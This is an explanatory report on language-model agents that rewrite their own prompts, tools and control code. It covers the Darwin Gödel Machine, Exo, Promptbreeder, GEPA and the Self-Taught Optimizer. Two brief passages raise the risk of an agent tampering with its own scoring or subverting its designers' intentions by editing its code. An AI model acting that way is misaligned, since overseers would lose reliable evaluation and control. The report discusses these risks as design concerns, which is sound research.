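# Language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and memory

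## The parts of a language-model agent and which of them it can rewrite

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model requests, and feeds the results into the next call. A coding agent is one that can read and write files and run programs. Most of a coding agent is itself stored in files, so it can edit itself if given access to them. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that reword their own instructions, write themselves new tools, keep notes for later use, or rewrite the program that calls the model. Nearly all of them use a *frozen model*, which means that the model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

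The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time *t* as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. An agent that changes only its scaffold moves from Σ_t to Σ_{t+1} while θ_{t+1} = θ_t. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a *harness*. This report uses the two words interchangeably, as does *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how changes to the harness affect coding agents. A new version of the harness can change which tools exist, what text the model receives and when the agent stops, without any change to the model.

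### One agent, part by part

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began their experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a deliberately small coding agent, which makes it a good example. The agent is a folder of Python code with access to a commercial model. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial.

That model, in this case Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is the frozen part. It takes in text and produces text, and it is stateless, meaning that no information persists from one call to the next (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*). The agent therefore has to resend all the information the model needs for the task with every call.

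The *system prompt* comes first in that text and holds the standing instructions. The small agent has a single opening prompt that gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the tests. Larger agents assemble theirs from several parts. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that builds the prompt from a persona, stored memory, advice on tools, rules of behaviour and a few other components. Developers typically write these components in configuration files with names like AGENTS.md.

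The *context* is all the text the model receives in one call, and it grows as the agent works. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when the model requests an action, the program performs it, appends the request and the output to the existing text, and calls the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call can use, and a few hundred actions may exhaust it. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

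*Tools* are the actions the model can request by name. The small agent has two: one runs shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer, and the other views, creates and overwrites files. Each tool is a piece of Python code with two functions, one that returns a description for the model to read and one that carries out the action. Adding a file to the right folder is enough to give the agent a new tool.

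*Memory* is text or data that the agent stores and loads into later calls. The small agent starts with no notes that carry over between tasks, but many agents keep them. Sumers and colleagues separate working memory, which holds the state of the current task, from long-term memory, which holds records of past episodes, facts and procedures, including the agent's own code. They consider writing to that code much riskier than recording an episode or a fact, because a bad edit can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own learning or decision-making procedures.

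The *control code* ties these parts together. Stripped to its core it is short:

```
context = system_prompt + memory + task
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply requests no tool: stop and return reply
    result = carry_out(reply.tool_request)
    context = context + reply + result
```

Two further parts, both outside the agent, are used to improve it. The *evaluator* is the set of tasks and code used to score an agent. For the Darwin Gödel Machine it was chiefly SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of Python software, each with tests hidden from the agent while it works. The *outer loop* is the program that selects which agent to modify next, sends the result to the evaluator and stores it in an *archive* of earlier versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round.

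### How an agent edits its own source

The agent can modify itself using the same procedure it uses for ordinary tasks. On an ordinary task, it receives the location of a project's code and a description of what to fix. To modify itself, it receives the location of its own code and a description of a proposed improvement.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model reads the agent's source and the log of a task it failed, then describes one improvement as a bug report. The agent explores the folder with its shell, opens the main file, `coding_agent.py`, with its file tool, and writes a new version. One of the edits that led to the best agent on SWE-bench added a function that rejects finished work if it is empty or changes only test files. Another edit nearby limited retries to three. An agent built from the new code behaves differently on every later task, although it runs on the same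 model that wrote the edit.

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can rewrite its own harness because the harness is code in files the agent can reach, and because revising it takes the same actions as ordinary work, namely reading files, editing them and running tests. Both conditions depend on the set-up as much as on the model's skill. *SelfSearch* (2026), for instance, adapts the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and lets it rewrite its instructions, its tools and the way it organizes a task. The agent cannot change a separate runtime, which contains the loop that passes text between model and tools, and which fixes the choice of model and the limits on execution. It can read records of earlier attempts but not change them. The *editable part* of a system is whatever the system is both able and allowed to rewrite, and the *fixed part* is the rest.

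Most of what a coding agent edits is outside the agent itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes repairing a user's program, which changes the product of the work, from self-evolution, which changes the system that does the work. By that standard, AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms by rewriting candidate programs, is solving tasks rather than evolving itself. Zhou and colleagues also reserve "self-evolving" for agents whose retained changes demonstrably help later on. *Self-modification* is a wider term for any change that a system makes to a part that shapes its own later behaviour, including changes that have no effect or do harm.

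### The Cartesian picture and the embedded agent

Formal theories of rational action mostly describe an agent that such edits could not reach. The agent is separate from its environment, and the two are connected by the actions the agent sends out and the observations it receives. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *Cartesian separation*, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) prefers the word "dualistic" and illustrates the idea with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about his brain. The mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected total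 reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can generate. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an *embedded agent*: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of the environment. These features undermine standard decision theory, in which an agent picks the action *a* that maximizes some function f(a). That setup presupposes that outcomes are a function of actions chosen from outside the world. Emmy's choice is part of the world, so it is unclear what function she should maximize. Because she can change herself, she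 also faces the problem of how to be sure that her changes will help and will leave her goals as they were.

A coding agent with a shell fits neither description exactly. It interacts with the computer through a well-defined channel, sending tool requests and receiving text. But the files that define its tools, instructions and loop can be among the things it acts on through that channel. One action can then change which actions are available afterwards, or how later observations reach the model. The frozen model is out of the agent's reach, like Alexei's brain, while the scaffold, like Emmy, is part of the environment being acted on. Where the agent ends and the environment begins depends on the test one applies.

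### Three arrangements that share a name

Papers on "self-improving agents" cover at least three arrangements, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

In the simplest arrangement, one system optimizes another. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues use as a point of contrast, a *meta-agent* designs other agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to design the next ones. The meta-agent itself doesn't change, so better designs don't improve its ability to design. Most automatic prompt optimizers have the same structure.

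A system can also edit itself between runs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a run as one execution of the loop, from the first prompt to the final answer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent spends a run producing a changed version of its own code, the evaluator tests that version, and the new agent may later modify itself in the same way. Strictly speaking, the agent edits a successor, since the parent remains unaltered in the archive. The code for this is almost the same as for plain optimization. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare their system with a control in which the original agent makes every edit, and the pseudocode for the two differs in a single symbol: `p.modify(p)` for the agent that edits itself and `g0.modify(p)` for the control.

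Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes improvements works from a handwritten prompt that the agent cannot edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard that fixed step as a bottleneck in *Hyperagents*. Their successor system combines the agent that solves tasks and the meta-agent that makes changes into one editable program. The meta-agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code at a given location.

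Finally, a system can edit itself during a run and continue the same task with the changes in place. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent only a shell and, after every step, a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent can then write a script and use it from the next step onward, but the control loop never changes. Exo permits much broader changes. Its agent can rewrite how it assembles its context, retrieves memories and improves itself, then request a switch to the new code mid-task.

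A faulty edit made during a run can disable the agent, which was the only thing that could have diagnosed and repaired the fault. Krentsel and colleagues call this danger fate-sharing. The same mistake does little harm between runs, because the broken successor fails its test and the parent is still there. A lesser problem is that editing during a run can waste computation. Model providers reuse their work on text that repeats from the previous call, and Bolin notes that changing the list of tools mid-conversation loses this saving. Live-SWE-agent should avoid this, since it runs its scripts through the shell and its declared list of tools stays the same.

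The surveys disagree about whether a change that lasts only until the end of a task should count. Ren and colleagues count only updates intended to outlast the task, and treat plans and working notes as temporary state. Zhou and colleagues also count updates reused only within a single task. The looser rule seems better now that some tasks run for days or weeks, because an early edit can affect thousands of later steps.

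### Four questions to ask of any such system

Self-rewriting agents can be compared by what they can edit, when an edit takes effect, what decides whether it stays, and what remains fixed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories: the target of an update, the feedback behind it, what later versions inherit, and outside control.

The timing of an edit affects how much evidence the system can use to judge it. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between adopting an edit early, which uses fresh feedback that may be incomplete, and waiting, which allows a broader test but delays any benefit. In their notation, if the system accepts a proposed agent Ã, then A_{t+1} = Ã; otherwise, A_{t+1} = A_t. The difficulty is in deciding whether to accept a proposal, and the tests used for this vary widely.

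| System | What it can edit | When the edit takes effect | What decides whether it stays | What remains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its prompts, tools and control code | In the next agent | The new agent must compile and still be able to edit code; its score affects how often it becomes a parent | Model, benchmark, outer loop, the prompt that asks for improvements |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the meta-agent | In the next agent | The new agent must compile; its score affects how often it becomes a parent | Model, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds, choice of parents |
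| Live-SWE-agent | Scripts that serve as tools | At the next step | The agent's own choice to go on using the script | Model, control loop |
| Exo | Prompts, tools, handling of context and memory, its strategy for improving itself | During the task, after a switch to the new code | A separate "guardian" program, which by default checks only that the code builds | Model, guardian, execution history, passwords and keys |

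A low bar for acceptance can be deliberate. The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to keep mediocre agents, on the theory that a poor version may lead to a good one several steps later. By contrast, Exo's default guardian rejects an edit that would not build but accepts one that builds and makes the agent worse.

Much of a self-rewriting agent is often fixed. Exo's protected core and the rest of its runtime come to about 20,000 lines of code, while the policy that the agent starts with and can edit has roughly 1,000. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for not letting the system change the evaluator and the outer loop: safety, fair comparison between runs, and the risk that the system would raise its score by tampering with the scoring. They add that every implemented system has some parts it cannot change, even if these are only its hardware and its objective. Their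 system can change more of itself than the Darwin Gödel Machine can, and in a preliminary experiment they also let it rewrite the rule that chooses which agents become parents.

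## Rewriting the prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of an agent to rewrite, since any text is a valid prompt, and small changes to it can have large effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model solved 34% of them with no instruction and 71.8% with the sentence "Let's think step by step." Researchers had found that sentence by hand, whereas automatic prompt optimization uses a program to search for effective prompts.

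### The basic loop

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method for rewriting a prompt. A program runs a handwritten prompt on a set of training examples and collects the ones the model gets wrong. It puts the prompt and the failures into a *meta-prompt*, a prompt that asks a model to write or revise other prompts. It tries the revisions on a second set of examples, the validation set, keeps the best and repeats. After at most three rounds, it measures the final prompt on a third set, the test set, which it did not use to choose the prompt.

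*Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) states the aim formally. Let Φ be the system, Π its prompts and Θ the frozen weights of its model. For a task x with marking information m, such as the correct answer, a metric μ gives the system's output a score between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for

Π* = arg max_Π E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ],

which means the prompts with the highest expected score on tasks of that kind. It may use at most B *rollouts*, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task, with its score. Because the optimizer needs only the outputs, it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

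Methods differ mainly in what the model is given when it writes a new prompt. Ren and colleagues sort them by whether they use numerical scores, verbal feedback, an evolving population of prompts, or "textual gradients", which are written criticism that replaces the numerical gradients used in training.

### Two early methods

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer. It shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs, collects about 50 guesses at the instruction behind them, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy when a model follows it. The chosen instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 language tasks in the main test. Asking for variants of the best guesses and scoring those added little after three rounds, so the default version skips this step.

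OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from Yang and colleagues, relies more on repetition. Its meta-prompt contains earlier prompts with their scores, ordered from worst to best, a few sample problems, and an instruction to write a prompt that would score higher. On GSM8K, OPRO produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 71.8% to 80.2%.

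An optimized prompt may suit only the model it was optimized for. The same experiment included a sentence that Automatic Prompt Engineer had found earlier, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". On OpenAI's InstructGPT, it had beaten "Let's think step by step" by 43.0% to 40.7%, but on PaLM 2-L it scored only 58.8%, 13 points below "Let's think step by step". The model that writes the prompts also matters. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that smaller models have trouble using OPRO's long histories.

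### Promptbreeder

People wrote the meta-prompts for both of these methods, and the wording stays the same throughout a run. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let the program change that wording as well. Their system has three levels of text. A *task-prompt* P tells the model how to answer questions. A *mutation-prompt* M tells it how to change a task-prompt, for example by explaining the instruction as a good teacher would to a child. A *hyper-mutation-prompt* H tells it how to change a mutation-prompt. With + for joining two texts,

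P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M).

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each usually holds two task-prompts, which the model applies one after the other, and one mutation-prompt. To create the first units, the program combines a one-sentence description of the problem with mutation-prompts and "thinking styles" drawn at random from handwritten lists. It then pairs the units, scores them on batches of 100 random training questions, and replaces the loser in each pair with a changed copy of the winner. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

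Promptbreeder makes each change with one of nine operators, chosen at random. Several rewrite a task-prompt, either alone or with other prompts from the population as a guide. Another gives the model a correct worked solution and asks what instruction could have led to it. Two operators create a new mutation-prompt, one from the problem description and a thinking style, the other by applying H to the existing mutation-prompt. Promptbreeder immediately uses the new mutation-prompt to revise the unit's task-prompt. Mutation-prompts are not scored, so one is kept only if the task-prompts in the same unit win.

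On GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L, the best result without worked examples was 83.9%, against 80.2% for OPRO. On a test of recognizing hate speech, two long evolved prompts reached 89%, while a one-line handwritten prompt scored 80%. Some winning prompts make no sense to a reader, because selection acts only on the score. The GSM8K winner was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark, and one of the two prompts for a set of addition problems was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." When units also carried worked examples, the examples accounted for most of the performance, and the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense.

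It is less clear how much Promptbreeder gained from evolving its mutation-prompts. In one GSM8K run, the operator that writes a mutation-prompt from scratch produced a better task-prompt 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the operator that revises an existing mutation-prompt and 12% for direct rewriting. In smaller runs (10 units and 200 evaluations), removing any of the self-referential operators nearly always hurt performance. These results are good reasons to vary the mutation-prompts.

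These results are weaker evidence that evolution discovered better mutation-prompts. The most successful mutation-prompt in the GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is the same, apart from spelling, as the hyper-mutation-prompt that Fernando and colleagues wrote themselves. The third most successful is nearly the same as one on their starting list. The operator with the 42% success rate ignores all earlier mutation-prompts, so its advantage cannot come from building on them.

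### GEPA

A score tells an optimizer that a prompt failed, but the transcript of the run often shows why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed a method around reading those transcripts. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts that at first contains only the starting, or *seed*, prompt. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system with it on three training tasks and record the *execution trace*: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
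3. Collect the scores, and any text the evaluator produces on the way to them, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
4. Show a model the prompt, the traces and the feedback, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks and discard it if the score has not improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

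When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system has several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarizing the results, GEPA revises them in turn, one per round.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the first step. Suppose there are three validation tasks and three prompts. Prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2; prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8; prompt C scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. C has the highest average, so a greedy search would revise only C. GEPA considers only prompts that hold the top score on at least one task, so it chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. C stays in the pool, and GEPA would still return it if the search ended there. The rationale is that A and B each contain something useful that the other lacks, and that a search tends to get stuck if it keeps revising the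 current leader. Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four tasks, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.05 points, keeping the top four raised it by 5.11, and the Pareto rule raised it by 12.44.

#### A prompt and its revision

In one task, a trusted model rewrites a user's request to get help from a more powerful outside model without revealing who the user is. The evaluator scores the quality of the final answer and how much private information leaked. The seed prompt is little more than an instruction to write a privacy-preserving version of the request.

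In an invented example, a user wants an email asking Dana Whitlock of Ellerton Foods to sign a contract by 14 March. Under the seed prompt, the trusted model sends out a request for "a polite email asking Dana W. of a food company in Ellerton to sign a contract by 14 March". The quality score is high, but the leakage score is poor. The reflecting model receives the user's request, the rewrite and both scores. Its feedback is that the rewrite should have removed the name instead of shortening it, and that it kept a place and a date the outside model did not need. The new prompt adds two rules: replace names with roles such as "a client", never with initials, and replace exact dates with approximate ones. On the next attempt, the trusted model sends a request for "a polite email asking a client to sign a contract soon".

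Both rules appear in the prompts GEPA produced for this task. In that run, the seed prompt scored 82.26, the next prompt on the path to the best one scored 90.99, and later ones passed 94. The prompts also included details from particular training examples. One version had an instruction to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" in place of the course code "HHV". GEPA's meta-prompt encourages this with an instruction to record every niche fact about the task in case the information is unavailable later.

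#### Results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, privacy and questions that require several searches. They kept separate test sets and compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that also selects worked examples for the prompt. On the smaller model, they also compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights.

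| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | not run |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, mostly to score candidate prompts. GRPO won on only one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, by 38% to 32%. Difficult mathematics depends less than the other tasks on conventions that a prompt can state.

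The loop optimizes for whatever the score rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt with facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins between its instructions. This prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the same competition from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

### Do the gains hold on newer models?

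The arithmetic tests that made the early methods famous now leave almost no room for improvement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 97% on GSM8K and a similar benchmark before any optimization, in a study of five models including GPT-5.2.

A fairer test needs newer models and *held-out tasks*, which the optimizer did not use to choose among prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two recent reasoning models, starting from a one-line prompt. On 250 held-out mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. It helped neither model on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. For Qwen, it returned the starting prompt unchanged. For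 DeepSeek, it chose a prompt that scored 1.3 points higher on the validation tasks but 0.8 points lower on the held-out ones, a small example of the risk of overfitting to the tasks used for selection.

HotpotQA had been one of GEPA's successes, with a gain of 20 points on Qwen3 8B. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the original experiment, the model had to write its own search queries, and the optimized prompt instructed it to look for documents that the first search had missed. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models the relevant paragraphs, mixed with irrelevant ones, so there was no search for a better prompt to improve.

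They call this limit *headroom*, H = s_max − s_base, where s_base is the score with the seed prompt and s_max is the best score any wording could achieve. No optimizer can gain more than H, and nobody can measure H directly because the best wording is unknown. H is larger when the seed prompt is weak. In a pilot that began from a carefully handwritten prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimizer found any improvement. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) also started GEPA from a handwritten prompt, this time for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens. Some of the large gains in earlier papers therefore reflect how little instruction the seed prompts contained.

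Other comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that four families of optimizer produced no significant gains on strong reasoning models, and performance collapsed in three of five unconstrained runs. It recommends retrieval or a larger model when the problem is missing knowledge. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely changed scores on reasoning benchmarks, and argues that GEPA memorizes details of its training problems. However, *p1* presents a rival optimizer, which did worse than GEPA at instruction-following. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared six optimizers on eight models using chess puzzles. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved six of the eight models, but optimization raised the running cost of all but one.

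Prompt optimization seems to work best when a task has rules that the model could not have guessed, such as what counts as a leak or how to write a second search query. It helps much less with reasoning that a newer model already does well. The gains in mathematics partly fit this pattern, since DeepSeek improved mostly by giving complete answers in a form that the scoring program could read. But Qwen's improvement came from solving more problems correctly, so better wording can still sometimes improve the substance of a current model's answers.

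The evidence on transfer between models is also mixed. Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini without changes and gained 9 points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt optimized for DeepSeek-V3.2 was excellent on that model but did worse than handwritten prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of a few dozen questions at most, so this result is weak evidence against transfer. But the InstructGPT sentence that failed on PaLM 2-L is further evidence against transfer, and it would be sensible to retest a prompt whenever the model changes.

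Newer models are also better at writing prompts. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) replaced GEPA's search procedure with an ordinary agent that has tools for running a prompt and inspecting the results. On the privacy task, the agent did worse than GEPA when both used GPT-4.1 Mini, but with GPT-5 it scored 93.1% and GEPA scored 91.1%. With a strong enough model, the agent also needed less feedback. When it saw only the combined score, without separate scores for quality and leakage, it fell to 85.3% with GPT-5 but reached 93.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. Much of GEPA's search procedure may therefore compensate for weaknesses that the best models no longer have.

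### What these optimizers can and cannot change

| System | What it can edit | When the edit takes effect | What decides whether it stays | What remains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Prompt Engineer | One instruction | When someone deploys the result | Accuracy on sample tasks | Model, meta-prompt, scoring |
| OPRO | One instruction | When someone deploys the result | Accuracy on training tasks | Model, meta-prompt template, scoring |
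| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts, mutation-prompts, worked examples | Mutation-prompts: during the search. The rest: on deployment | Winning a contest on random training questions | Model, hyper-mutation-prompt, operators, scoring, order of the prompts |
| GEPA | Every prompt in the system | When someone deploys the result | Improvement on three tasks, then validation scores | Model, control code, meta-prompt, scoring |

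In all four systems, the search ends before the prompt goes into use. An agent with a GEPA prompt will follow it unchanged, however often the agent fails, unless someone runs the optimizer again. Agentic Context Engineering, by contrast, can keep revising an agent's instructions while the agent works. In Automatic Prompt Engineer, OPRO and GEPA, one system optimizes another, and the meta-prompt stays the same even when both use the same model, as in GEPA's experiments with Qwen3 8B.

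Promptbreeder departs from this arrangement during the search, because a new mutation-prompt changes how the program makes later edits. That is self-modification in the sense used here, but a limited kind. After the search, the language model uses only the task-prompts and any worked examples to answer questions. The hyper-mutation-prompt also never changes, so Promptbreeder still has a fixed instruction, one level higher up. Fernando and colleagues also point out that the system can generate new ways of producing variants but not of judging them.

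The optimizer does not have to be separate from the agent. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose coding assistant, includes a prompt that explains GEPA's procedure in ordinary English and asks the assistant to carry it out. The assistant does the work that GEPA assigns to a separate program, and the prompt it improves belongs to an agent from the same software framework.

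## The Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves itself

Promptbreeder can rewrite the text that its program sends to a model, but not the program itself. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), made the program editable too. STOP starts with a short Python program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on its own source code. The model, which was the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in the main experiments, stays frozen. *Dalek* (2026) calls STOP a minimal form of the central loop in self-improvement research, and it is small enough to follow in full.

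### Improvers and their scores

An *improver* is a program that takes a solution and a way to score it, and returns a better solution. The score comes from a *utility* u, which has two parts: a function that assigns a number to any solution, and a text description of that function for the model to read, usually its source code. A *task* is a pair (u, s), where s is a starting solution. In these experiments every solution is itself a program. With L for the language model, an improver I produces a new solution

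s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s).

Improving an improver requires a score for improvers. STOP uses the *meta-utility* û, which is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of practice tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

An improver is a string of source code, so it can serve as the solution in a task whose utility is û. This gives the update rule

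I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

I_{t−1} appears twice on the right because it is both the improver and the program being improved. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver, I_0, by hand, and it is called the *seed improver*. The outer loop applies the rule for a preset number of rounds.

The practice tasks are only a sample, so an improver might score well on them and badly elsewhere. Zelikman and colleagues prove a bound on that risk. Given n independent tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, the meta-utility of every improver of at most l characters is within

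ε = √[(l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

of its expected score on new tasks of the same kind, where |Σ| is the number of different characters available. The bound is much too loose to say anything about the experiments. For an improver of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, getting ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 460,000 tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task.

### One round, step by step

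In outline, the seed improver is:

```
improve(solution, utility, model):
    request = instructions + solution + utility.description
    candidates = several replies of the model to request
    return the candidate with the highest utility
```

The instructions tell the model that it is an expert programmer and ask for a creative, non-trivial improvement. The first round then runs as follows:

1. The outer loop calls the seed improver with û as the utility and the seed improver's own source code as the solution.
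2. The seed improver puts that source code into its request, adds the description of û, and asks GPT-4 for several improved versions.
3. It computes û for each version. To do so, it runs the version on the practice task five times, and each time the version sends GPT-4 its own requests for a better solution. The average score of the five results is the version's meta-utility.
4. It returns the version with the highest meta-utility, which becomes I_1.

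In the second round, I_1 receives its own source code. If GPT-4 has changed the program to request three batches of candidates instead of one, the search for I_2 uses three batches.

GPT-4 writes the new improvers and also answers their requests when they are tested, so each round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4, even with limits on every improver. In Zelikman and colleagues' example, an improver may call the model six times, for up to six replies each, and may use the scoring function 37 times, one more than the 36 candidates it could collect.

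The description of û explains how the score is computed but omits the practice tasks. GPT-4 therefore has to find a better general method for improving programs, because it cannot build tricks for one particular task into the improver.

The whole improver is editable, including its prompt, its search method and the last line, which chooses the winner. GEPA and Promptbreeder keep that choice in fixed code. STOP fixes only the model, the meta-utility, the limits and the number of rounds, and each improver's code determines how it uses the scores. The seed improver compares the new versions only with one another, so it returns one of them even if all are worse than the current program.

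### Results on one task

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, in discussing STOP and Promptbreeder, that an improver that can be edited does not necessarily improve. To test whether STOP's improver got better, Zelikman and colleagues chose a puzzle called *learning parity with noise*. Each instance has a hidden set of positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. In a four-bit version with positions 1 and 3 hidden, the string 1011 has two ones in the hidden positions, so its label is 0. The solver sees 100 labelled strings, a few of them with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 more. Random guessing gets half of them right on average.

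The puzzle is quick to score and has few ready-made solutions online. During self-improvement, the utility was a solver's average accuracy on 20 instances. The final test used 50 new instances of the same puzzle, so it measured transfer to new data but not to new kinds of problems.

With GPT-4, the seed improver produced solvers with a mean accuracy of about 61%. Over five independent runs, the mean rose during the first one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues also ran two simpler methods ten times each. Asking for a single improvement, with no scoring, gave 57.7%, or 49.6% including failed attempts. A greedy method, which uses every permitted call, keeps the best result and repeats, gave 64.2%. Its lead over the seed improver suggests that using more of the permitted calls adds about three points on this puzzle, without any self-improvement.

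With weaker models, the program made itself worse. Mean performance with GPT-3.5 fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. The ideas were often reasonable, but the code was too simple or wrong. Some improvers returned their input unchanged, which ended all progress because they could then only reproduce themselves. Performance declined more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, mainly because its edits were small and mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

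GPT-3.5 failed because it was worse than GPT-4 at revising the improver, a weakness that was not apparent from its score on the puzzle. Its seed improver scored 65%, four points above GPT-4's, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solvers that ran out of time, including one that trained a small neural network for a thousand rounds.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) rate the design of this experiment highly in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They examined 20 established works on self-improvement, eight of which claim to have produced a better improver. STOP was the only one of the eight to run earlier and later improvers from identical starting points. They call the result mixed because self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

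One explanation for the difference is that the frozen model limits what any scaffold can do. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can improve what a model can do, but only up to a limit set by its weights. They propose an experiment to test this but do not run it. STOP's results fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because performance with GPT-3.5 usually got worse and so may never have come near that limit. Zelikman and colleagues leave open whether a better scaffold and a larger budget could make up for a weaker model.

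### Results on new tasks

An improver that works only on parity puzzles would be of little use, so Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, after four rounds, and applied it unchanged to five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a problem from a programming competition) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
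| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities at sites, with preferences) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
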